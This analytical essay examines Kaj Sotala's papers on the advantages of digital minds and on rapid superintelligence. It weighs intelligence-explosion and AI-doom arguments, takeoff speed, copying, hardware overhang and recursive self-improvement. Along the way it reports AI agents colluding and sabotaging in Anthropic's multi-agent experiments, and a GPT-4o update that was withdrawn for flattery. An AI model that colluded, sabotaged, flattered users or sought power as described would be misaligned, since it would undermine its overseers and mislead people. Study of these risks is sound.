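# Kaj Sotala on the advantages of digital minds and the feasibility of rapid superintelligence

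## What the two papers ask

Kaj Sotala has written two papers on how artificial minds might come to surpass human ones. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists the advantages a mind running on a computer could have over a human one. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) examines how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how easily it could get there in terms of time and resources. Sotala wrote the first paper at the University of Helsinki, while also a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the second at the Foundational Research Institute.

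A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be an upload, a hypothetical human mind copied into software, or an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that people build from scratch. An AGI can handle the broad range of tasks that humans can, but it need not resemble the human psyche at all. Designers could make an AGI easy to understand and alter, whereas an upload would inherit whatever is hard to understand about the brain. In 2012, Sotala put both decades to centuries away, and cited a survey at a 2011 conference whose median answer gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2050.

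In the 2012 paper, Sotala uses the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He then broadens this to optimization power, an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on its resources and allies as well as its intelligence. A mediocre general with a large army can have more optimization power than a brilliant one with no army. Sotala defines an "advantage" as anything that might lead digital minds to gather more optimization power than humans, so money and numbers count even though neither makes a mind more intelligent. He considers the danger that digital minds, as a group, will end up with more optimization power than humanity and very different goals.

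The 2017 paper uses the narrower concept of superintelligence, which covers cognitive ability but not military or financial resources. It takes its definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

### Where the list came from

The 2012 list had a shorter predecessor in Sotala's *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010), a five-page paper for a European conference on computing and philosophy. Its four categories of advantage were already close to the later ones, though it covered copying under "other advantages from software" and most of the discussion of human bias under self-improvement. Its conclusion that AI could become "close to impossible for humanity to effectively control" was blunter than anything in the longer paper.

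The longer paper began as a collaboration with Zack M. Davis, who withdrew from it. Sotala writes in the acknowledgments that it might not have existed without Davis's early work. Sotala posted a draft, *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, and some of the readers' comments influenced the paper. One reader thought an academic audience would prefer the philosopher David Chalmers as an authority to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk; Sotala replied that he had forgotten about Chalmers and would add him. Another couldn't follow a passage on parallel computing, and he promised to clarify it. The reader who recommended Chalmers also found the draft "kind of lacking in meat". That criticism is partly fair even of the published version, which surveys a lot of material but contains few measurements.

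Most of the ideas on the list were other people's, as the paper's citations make plain. The economist Robin Hanson had worked out what might happen to an economy whose employers can copy workers. Carl Shulman had described how uploads might coordinate by copying, deleting and restoring themselves. Yudkowsky and Chalmers had written about recursive self-improvement, a process in which a mind's changes to itself make it better at making further changes. Sotala brought all this into one inventory with four headings:

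- Hardware advantages come from the computer, which can get faster or larger in a way that a human brain can't.
- Self-improvement advantages come from a mind's access to its own code, which might let it rewrite its algorithms, design new mental faculties and change its motivations.
- Co-operative advantages come from the ability to make copies, which could share goals and skills and communicate with few misunderstandings.
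- Human handicaps are the biases, misreadings of non-human minds and socially convenient beliefs that people carry and a digital mind might lack.

### Good's argument

An inventory like this matters because an older and more famous argument leans on it. The statistician I. J. Good published that argument in 1965, in a few sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

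1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any that humans can design.
4. Suppose humans designed the ultraintelligent machine. Then it is one of the machines that humans can design, and it can design something better than itself.
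5. Similar reasoning applies to the new machine, and to the one after that.
6. If each machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

The weak step in Good's argument is the last one, because machines can keep improving forever without improving much in total. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the successor designs one that is 5% more intelligent, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. To reach an explosion, the argument also needs a premise about the size of the gains.

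Chalmers makes the missing claim explicit. He writes "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His key premise is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it. He distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines that think faster need less time to design still faster ones. Either could happen without the other. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work as the designers experience it, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the total never exceeds four years, though physical limits would stop the process before it reached infinite speed.

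### The decisive advantage premise

In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher went through Sotala's list and asked what purpose it served. He concluded that it supports a claim he named the Decisive Advantage Thesis, that future AIs would have decisive advantages over humans, and that two separate arguments implicitly rely on this claim.

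In Good's argument, an ultraintelligent machine will out-design humans only if it beats them on all the cognitive abilities that designing intelligent machines requires. Danaher adds that if the advantages weren't decisive, an intelligence explosion would already be under way. That seems a little hasty. Humans do improve their own tools and institutions, and those improvements help them make others, but as Sotala points out, the core of the human brain has stayed the same throughout. So machines would have to differ from humans in some way, but a modest advantage that compounds could be enough, even if it isn't decisive at the outset.

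The other is an argument for catastrophe, which Danaher sets out in four lines:

1. If some entity is vastly more powerful than us, and its goals contradict or undermine ours, doom is likely to follow.
2. Any AI of greater than human intelligence that we create is likely to be vastly more powerful than us.
3. Any such AI is likely to have goals that contradict or undermine ours.
4. So if there is such an AI, doom is likely to follow.

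The second line here is the decisive advantage. Without it, an AI with hostile goals would be no more worrying than a human with the same goals. Nothing on Sotala's list concerns the third line, which is about the AI's goals. For that, the 2012 paper relies on earlier work by Yudkowsky and others, who argue that only a narrow subset of possible goals would turn out well for humans.

Danaher thinks the advantages add up to "a reasonably powerful case" for his thesis, but that this is not enough, because they must also be of a kind that leads to a recursive explosion or to doom. He finds the link to the catastrophe argument stronger than the link to Good's argument, and says that both need more work.

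He is right about this, and the point is easy to miss in a long list. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at long division, but that doesn't help it gain power or design a better mind. Among the items Sotala names, perfect co-operation between copies might help a group win or hold power while doing little for its ability to design a better mind. A talent for finding inefficiencies in one's own code would help mainly with design. An item that supports one of the two arguments doesn't automatically support the other, so the length of the list is very weak evidence for either.

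### How fast is fast?

Neither argument establishes a particular speed. Chalmers writes that AI++ would come "soon after" AI+, which he defines as within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes his finer scale for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A slow takeoff that lasted decades would be enough to make Chalmers's conclusion true.

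Sotala uses an older term, hard takeoff, for a rise in an AI's capability and influence so quick that the AI becomes dominant before humans can properly react. This defines speed relative to how fast people and institutions can respond, while Bostrom's scale uses calendar time. A six-month takeoff would be moderate for Bostrom but could still be hard in Sotala's sense if governments needed a year to agree on a response.

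Bostrom models the speed with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, while Sotala uses it to mean everything an agent can use to achieve its goals. The equation is true by definition, so the dispute is over how the two quantities change. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of progress doubles, but if recalcitrance also doubles, the rate stays the same.

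Bostrom expects effort to surge after a point he calls crossover, when the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how far off that point can be. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement then saves them 0.05% of their time, so they make the next one 1.0005 times as fast, which is recursive self-improvement but too small to notice.

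A comment beneath the guide questions what a list of advantages can show about how fast AI would improve. Bostrom suggests that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by reading the whole internet or by moving to much more hardware. The commenter asks why such an AI would not have done both already, on its way up to human level. Developers use whatever source of improvement they can get, so an advantage that a weaker system could also exploit will have produced steady progress and been mostly used up by the time the stronger one arrives. Another reader suggests that the ability to use these resources might itself appear suddenly, but concedes that this would need its own explanation. The objection seems serious for every advantage except those that need something like human-level ability before they become useful.

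People who have long thought about the question disagree about it. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes a participant in an intelligence explosion workshop who was struck by how confident people were in opposing views. Some expected self-improvement to be too fast for society to adapt, so that the winner takes all. Others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge.

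### Having advantages, their size and their speed

It helps to distinguish three claims: that AI has advantages over humans, that these advantages are large, and that they arrive quickly. Evidence for one may not support the others. Good's argument requires large advantages, and a hard takeoff also requires them to arrive quickly.

The 2012 paper is mostly about whether the advantages exist. It gives scattered figures for their size but no overall estimate, and Sotala calls the extent to which digital minds could realize them an open question. On speed, he says the most important factors are how hardware grows and how modifiable minds are, meaning how easily someone can understand a mind and usefully change it. He defends assuming a hard takeoff for safety planning, since it leaves the least time to prepare, but he doesn't predict one. He also complains that the debate over it distracts from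 slower dangers. For example, digital minds might stay weak for years until a breakthrough in hardware or software, or rival coalitions might hold each other in check until something upsets the balance.

The 2017 paper addresses size and speed directly. It treats size as a question about learning, namely how much better than humans an AI could become at using small amounts of data to predict which actions will further its goals. Sotala concludes that AI could probably outperform humans substantially in many domains, and that it might get there very fast if the remaining improvements were mainly a matter of scaling up. He expressly leaves out the state of technology when such an AI arrives, including the other AI systems that people could use to detect it and respond. But a hard takeoff requires an AI to become dominant, and whether it could depends on those other systems as well as on its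 own abilities.

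## Faster hardware and copying

Sotala starts from a computer with roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain, and counts any hardware capacity beyond that as an advantage for digital minds. The extra power might let one mind think faster or consider more at once, or it might be used to run more minds.

### Thinking faster

Serial power is how quickly a computer gets through steps that must follow one another. A mind with twice the brain's serial power might live through two seconds for each of ours. Even a mind that is only 10% faster gains 36.5 days of thinking a year. Sotala concludes that such a mind would outcompete any mind with the same skills and resources, which seems too strong. An extra month of thinking can decide a race to a patent, but it does little for a biologist waiting for cells to grow.

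Current models already write much faster than people. The research group Epoch AI spot-checked leading models for *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) and found that they produce about 30 to 60 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is 1,350 to 2,700 words a minute. A fast typist manages about 100. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) use 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* Models read even faster than they write, because they process all the words of a text in parallel. By Epoch AI's idealized calculation, an 8,000-token text takes up about a millisecond of computing on a rack of 72 chips. A person reading at 380 words a minute would need 16 minutes.

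A model that produces text faster than a person doesn't necessarily finish work faster, though. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Generating those tokens one after another at 35 a second would take between 48 minutes and 8 hours. On other tasks, such as translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would amount to. So Sotala's comparison works only for minds that make equal progress with each thought.

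The extreme case is the "speed explosion", in which design cycles become ever shorter. Sotala concedes that it would continue only until it met a bottleneck, such as the time needed to manufacture the computers. If a two-year generation consists of 18 months of design and 6 months of manufacturing, and each generation doubles the designers' speed, successive generations take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, but never less than 6. Computing speed would still double almost twice a year, but it would no longer approach infinity within a finite time.

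### Adding processors

In 2012 Sotala noted that computers were gaining more from extra processors than from faster ones. Whether that speeds up a mind depends on how much of its work the processors can share. Amdahl's law gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, and n is the number of processors. If f is 0.95 and n is 1,000, the speedup is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20. A million processors would barely increase the speedup, because the 5% of the work that has to be done in order would still take the same amount of time.

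Sotala counters this with the computer scientist John Gustafson's point that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems, in which mainly the parallel part grows. A thousand processors can finish a job with 5 hours of serial work and 95 hours of parallel work in just over 5 hours. But if they run for the full 100 hours, they can do the 5 serial hours and then 95,000 hours' worth of parallel work, which would take a single processor almost eleven years. A reader of Sotala's draft gave a simpler example, in which 1,000 processors may be no better than two or three on a kilobyte of data but stay useful for a long time on a petabyte.

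For a mind, a larger problem might mean following more trains of thought or weighing more factors in a decision, which Sotala compares to having a bigger working memory. He cites correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species as evidence that this would raise general intelligence. The evidence is weak, since brains differ in much besides size and none is a thousand times larger than the next largest.

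### Copies and wages

Extra hardware can also run more minds. Producing a human worker takes nine months of gestation and two or three decades of growing up, and American parents spend $216,000 to $252,000 on a child's first 18 years. Copying a digital mind takes very little time and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware.

Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that copying would push wages down to about the cost of running a copy. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run and the going wage is $30, each new copy makes a profit, so people keep making them until competition leaves a wage that barely covers the $2. Hanson still expects total wealth to rise. In Sotala's account, each copy would be poor, but together the copies would control a great deal of wealth. If a million copies each saved one cent an hour for a year, each would have less than $90, but together they would have almost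 $88 million.

The copies could pool that money only if they acted together, and a million poor workers with separate plans have little power. Sotala admits that uploads may be no better at cooperating than people are, in which case copying could even be a disadvantage for them. Whether copies would cooperate depends on their goals, which copying alone doesn't determine. If chips are scarce, running a copy also means paying a high rent for hardware, and much of the gain goes to whoever owns the chips.

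### How many copies?

Sotala estimates that a mind could multiply to 12,000 copies, and gives the inputs to the estimate but not the calculation. The estimate uses FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), a measure of computing power.

1. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science, reached about 10^15 FLOPS with 290,000 active clients, or 3.4 × 10^9 each.
2. A future personal computer is 100 times as powerful, at 3.4 × 10^11.
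3. A mind gets the use of 350,000 of these, for a total of 1.2 × 10^17.
4. Each copy needs 10^13, so there is room for about 12,000.

In the third step, Sotala uses the highest figure he cites for the size of a network of hijacked computers. According to another study he cites, the effective size rarely exceeds a few thousand. With 3,500 machines, the estimate would be 120 copies, so it is hard to agree with him that his estimate is "relatively conservative".

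The fourth step matters far more. Elsewhere, Sotala cites estimates of 10^11 and 10^14 FLOPS for running a mind, and 10^18 to 10^25 for running an upload in real time. The table applies these estimates to the same 350,000 machines and to one chip from Nvidia's GB200 racks, which can do about 10^16 low-precision operations a second.

| FLOPS per mind | Copies on 350,000 machines | Copies on one GB200 chip |
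|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 1.2 million | 100,000 |
| 10^13 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^14 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 10^18 (lowest for an upload) | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Depending on how much computing a mind needs, the same hardware could run over a million minds or not even one. The figure of 12,000 therefore rests mostly on a guess about that requirement, and the paper offers no way to narrow it down.

Today's models narrow it a little. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 35 tokens a second, that is 3.5 × 10^12 to 2.1 × 10^13 FLOPS, a range that includes Sotala's 10^13. GPT-5 couldn't do everything a human worker can, so this doesn't establish what an AGI needs, but it is some evidence that useful minds can run on far less computing power than an upload would need.

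FLOPS also leave out memory. The open model Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI uses for its calculations, takes up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in memory. A chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and copies that run together can share the fetching. In Epoch AI's idealized model, going from 200 to 400 simultaneous users on one rack lengthens the work by only about 10%. Longer contexts, however, greatly reduce output. The Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of context, but only 500 million with 128,000. At 35 tokens a second per instance, that is enough for about 570 million simultaneous instances with the shorter context and 14 million with the longer one.

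Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone had enough hardware in 2025 to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that its AI could do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They divided the tokens its models could generate in a day by the number that would match a person's working day. When they instead divided OpenAI's computing power by an estimate for the human brain, 10^15 FLOPS, they got only about 100,000. Thirteen years after Sotala's estimate, the result still depends mainly on how one measures the equivalent of one person. But even the lowest of these figures is well above 12,000, so running large numbers of copies no longer requires speculative hardware.

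### Is there a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang arises if computers improve faster than the software for minds. By the time the software works, there is already far more computing power than it needs, so the new mind can immediately speed up or multiply. Sotala also claims more broadly that "the faster hardware advances, the steeper the takeoff". He reasons that many of the other advantages, such as overcoming biases and designing new mental faculties, get stronger with better hardware.

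By January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At roughly 10^15 FLOPS each, they could run 150 million minds that each need 10^14 FLOPS. But companies bought these chips to run AI and are already using them, so a new mind would have to displace other work. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while its rough proxies for demand grow about tenfold.

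A developer can do that with its own chips by replacing an old model with a new one. But if the two are the same size, millions of copies of the new model replace millions of copies of the old one, so the number of copies doesn't jump. The overhang would produce a sudden change only if the new model were much better than the old one, or could do some crucial job that the old one couldn't do at all.

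There is still some slack, because most AI computing power probably lies outside the leading labs, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. A lab with a far better model could outbid other users and grow quickly without a single new chip. Once the leading labs have most of the supply, their growth will depend on total production. That is hard to hurry. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. It planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

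Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents has grown faster. Even at 4.6-fold a year, capacity grows only about 12% in four weeks. So Sotala's claim about growth holds for a takeoff that lasts years. In one that lasts weeks, the AI is limited to roughly the hardware that exists at the start, though better algorithms could get more out of it.

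### Many agents on one proof

In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents that divided up the work of rewriting a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. It establishes the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

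The work was unusually easy to divide. Axiom's staff gave the agents a blueprint with 108 milestones, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have put online in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Once everyone agrees on what a theorem states, one agent can prove it while another builds on it. But the agents also ran into 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, and the most serious forced the team to prove part of the theorem differently. The project shows that dozens of agents can work on one proof, but Axiom reports no run with a single agent for comparison, so it is unclear how much each agent added.

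A team based mainly at Tsinghua University did make such a comparison while formalizing parts of the same classification. Its system ran independent tasks in parallel, but changes that could affect the whole project were made one at a time. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that this was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel runs. By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 4.2 means that at least 76% of the work ran in parallel. If the remaining 24% was all serial, adding more agents would not have made the project much faster.

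Organization also matters. Anthropic's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem with several agents failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after it moved to a platform with a shared map of theorem statements, as Anthropic recounts in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A thousand people who check a plan bring a thousand backgrounds to it, whereas a thousand copies of one mind may all miss the same flaw. Even different models err alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n forecasters have errors of equal size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent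 ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation r between forecasters' errors is 0.2, a huge crowd is equivalent to five independent forecasters. If r is 0.77, even a million forecasters are equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. Copies of a single model would presumably do no better, and improving the model may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

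*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found no benefit from voting over using the best single model. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The best reply is that voting is a poor use of copies. A hundred copies that each translate a different theorem produce a hundred translations, however alike their minds are. When answers can be checked, only one copy needs to be right. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so using a reliable checker to pick the answers could easily have beaten the best model. Fifteen copies of one model would probably have answered fewer of the questions correctly between them. For proofs, Lean is such a checker, and it rejects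 an invalid step even if every agent believes the step is valid. But it can't detect whether the agents have all misread what a theorem was supposed to state.

Copies therefore add the most where people can divide the work and check the results, and much less where the work calls for judgment. AI research, the job that matters most to an intelligence explosion, involves both kinds of work. Experiments can show which ideas work, but they also need chips. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario from 2025, a leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The copies use only 6% of its computing power, while research experiments use 35%. If copies share the same bad ideas, and only experiments can expose them, adding copies will soon speed up research less than adding chips to test the copies' ideas.

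## Self-modification, cooperation and freedom from human biases

A mind that could improve its own thinking would depend less on numbers. Most of the other advantages in Sotala's 2012 paper require that the mind can be modified. A digital mind with access to its source code could edit the way it thinks, but only if it understood its design well enough to know which changes make sense. An AGI might gain that understanding by reading its own design documents, which an upload would not have.

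Sotala suggests that a mind could also modify itself by trial and error. It might make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change something in each, test them for a long time, and delete those that hadn't improved. In his example of recursive self-improvement, an AGI gets better at recognizing patterns, which lets it notice inefficiencies in itself. Correcting those inefficiencies frees up computing time to look for more.

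### Better algorithms

The simplest change is to replace a standard algorithm with a faster one from a published paper. To show how much a mind might gain, Sotala cites a report by the US president's council of science advisers on a benchmark problem in production planning. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times as fast at solving it:

1,000 (better hardware) × 43,000 (better algorithms) = 43,000,000

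At that rate, a problem that took 82 years in 1988 took one minute in 2003. The new hardware with the old algorithms would have taken 30 days, and the new algorithms on the old hardware less than 17 hours. The algorithms doubled in speed every year for 15 years, while hardware speed grew by less than 60% a year.

Humans made all of these gains. The gains show that the old algorithms could be improved a lot, but not that a mind can find such improvements by inspecting itself. Planning is also a precisely defined mathematical problem, and a faster program reaches the same answer sooner. Nobody has a comparable definition of good thinking, so it is hard to say how much a mind could be improved.

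A recent equivalent for language models is less dramatic. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient, or about 24% a year. Designs may matter more in large models. But if better data is the main source of progress, a mind that rewrites its own code can make only the smaller part of the gains that way, and needs better training data for the rest.

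### New senses and editable motives

A mental module is a part of a mind that specializes in one kind of information, such as faces or language. Sotala argues that specialized modules work better than general ones because they exploit regularities in a problem. A mind that could design new modules might eventually outperform humans in any domain, even on equal hardware. A better module for designing modules would help it design all the others.

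As an example, Sotala cites Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, because vision picks out what stays the same. A mind with a sense for code would similarly perceive two programs as the same thing if one computed the Fibonacci numbers by calling itself and the other by running a loop. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same job, so such a sense would have to rely on patterns in the programs that people actually write.

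Language models have become good at code through general training on text and code, without anyone designing a module for it. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent. If new faculties come from training, a mind can acquire them only as fast as it can train a successor, which is much slower than editing a file.

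Sotala also hopes that digital minds could escape boredom, fatigue and burnout. An AGI might not need boredom. Uploads could save a snapshot of themselves while rested and motivated, and restore it when they got tired. But the restored copy would not remember work done since the snapshot, so this would suit short tasks better than long projects.

A mind that can edit its motives can also damage them. One risk is wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. For example, an upload that dreads the deaths of its friends might give itself the delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards it may not want to repair the damage, because it believes nothing is wrong. Even without delusions, a mind might alter its motives in a way that makes it worse at pursuing its original goals. Sotala suggests formally proving that a change preserves the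 goals, or intensively testing altered copies. Testing seems more practical, but it can miss faults that appear only in situations nobody thought to test.

### Copies with a common goal

The economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups of selfish people struggle to achieve even goals they share. Suppose each of 1,000 people can pay $100 for something that brings the group $1,000, split equally. If everyone pays, each gets $1,000 back. But each person gets only $1 back from their own payment, so each would rather let the others pay. Someone who received 30% of the benefit would pay willingly, which is why a large company may lobby for its whole industry while its smaller rivals contribute nothing.

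Copies that care only about the group would each count the full $1,000, and would need no contracts or police to make them pay. Sotala writes that such copies might even accept being deleted as long as others survived. But if the original wants money for itself, each of its copies will too.

Danaher, in his IEET post, doubts that designers could remove self-interest so easily. He suggests that self-interest might be a "good trick" that any superintelligent machine would adopt, and notes that even ants don't cooperate perfectly. Sotala points out that an agent must usually survive to achieve its goals, but thinks this matters less to a mind with many copies. This argument addresses survival better than competition for resources, because two copies that want the same outcome may still disagree about which of their projects should get the chips.

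Sotala also expects digital minds to communicate better. People misunderstand one another partly because they attach different concepts to the same words, but copies of a mind would share the same concepts. Minds might also exchange thoughts directly, or package a skill as a module and share it as soon as one of them had mastered it. Today's models share skills more crudely. Every copy of a model has the skills its developer trained into it, but anything a copy discovers while working stays with that copy unless it writes the discovery down.

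*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 Anthropic agents, all running the same model, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. Anthropic's earlier formalization had taken dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a platform built for the purpose. The new team was about nine times as fast and used a third as many tokens, but it also had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project.

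One agent led the team and 999 helped, so it wasn't a leaderless superorganism. They all worked towards a list of 60 statements that a computer could check. The software also sent the leader 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going, so even a mind that doesn't get tired may need prompting to continue.

Agents do worse without a hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle with peers that have their own goals. The company's experiments with groups of Claude agents revealed coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. This supports Danaher's doubt, since copies of one model can work against each other when their situations differ. Collusion is a form of cooperation, but it helps the agents'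 developers only if they want what the agents are colluding to achieve.

### Human handicaps

Sotala's list of human weaknesses includes people's tendency to answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. Someone asked how much a company will have grown in five years may answer based on how fast it has grown so far. A mind that could edit this habit might check for reasons why growth could stop. More intelligent people are less prone to some biases, including overconfidence and hindsight bias. Sotala takes this as a sign that these biases come partly from limited computing power.

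Another weakness of human reasoning is that people hold beliefs for social gain. Someone who sincerely expects to succeed can recruit allies more easily, even if they are wrong. Sotala thinks that if human reasoning is biased strongly enough towards popular or self-serving theories, a mind without that bias could be "immensely more effective" at finding true ones.

Language models make freedom from human biases look like a less secure advantage. They learn from human writing, including its mistakes, and developers then train many of them on people's ratings of their answers. These ratings can reward a model for telling people what they want to hear, which is much like holding beliefs for social gain. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it had become too flattering and agreeable. Models can also have biases that aren't especially human, as the correlated errors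 of forecasting models suggest. Developers would therefore have to work to free a digital mind from human biases, since running on a computer doesn't guarantee it.

People also tend to imagine non-human minds as human, even when told not to. Sotala thought that an AGI might, conversely, start out without a good model of human behavior. Language models have largely avoided this problem because they are trained on so much human writing. People still find it hard to judge what AI does for them. METR, an organization that tests leading AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found the survey weak evidence, partly because earlier work had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

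### Can anyone understand a mind well enough to change it?

Sotala acknowledges that most of these advantages shrink if minds are hard to modify. He cites Richard Loosemore's argument that a mind's overall behavior may not be predictable from the behavior of its parts, in which case nobody could derive intelligence from mathematical rules. He also asks whether the core of intelligence has a compact theory, as relativity does, or is a collection of special tricks, like a Swiss army knife. A compact theory might allow sudden leaps, while improving a collection of tricks would probably be slow.

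If Loosemore is right, a mind could still try similar designs one after another, and AI companies already work much like this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. So people can improve minds that they don't fully understand, but it takes a lot of computing power.

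Another objection, from James Bach, is that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would only give them more of the same kind of power. Sotala replies that an organization can add people to work in parallel but can't make them think faster. It can use peer review against bias, but it may develop groupthink. It also becomes less efficient as it grows, small interest groups can hijack its goals, and it can't design new mental modules for its members. This reply works against a university but less well against an AI company, which designs minds and can use them to help design the next ones. Whether that leads to runaway progress depends on how much each generation of AI helps to build the next.

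### Do ideas get harder faster than AI gets better?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, philosopher David Thorstad (2022) thinks that such progress would soon slow down. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, US regulators approved more than 40 drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that productivity falls because the remaining problems are harder, not because of the researchers, so AIs doing research would face the same decline.

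Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent mind is proportionately better at designing minds, and supports this by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could. Thorstad finds this evidence weak because it is a single example from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, and because many people as intelligent as Turing couldn't have done the same work.

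Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. This argument is weaker than it looks because the rating scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to settle the matter with data. They accept that ideas get harder to find and ask whether better AI makes up for it. Their condition for progress that keeps accelerating, even if a company adds no people or chips, is:

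return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Their rough estimates are as follows:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. This factor already includes Thorstad's point about ideas.
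2. The effect of algorithms on AI is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
3. The effect of AI on research therefore has to exceed 1/6.5. In other words, each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.
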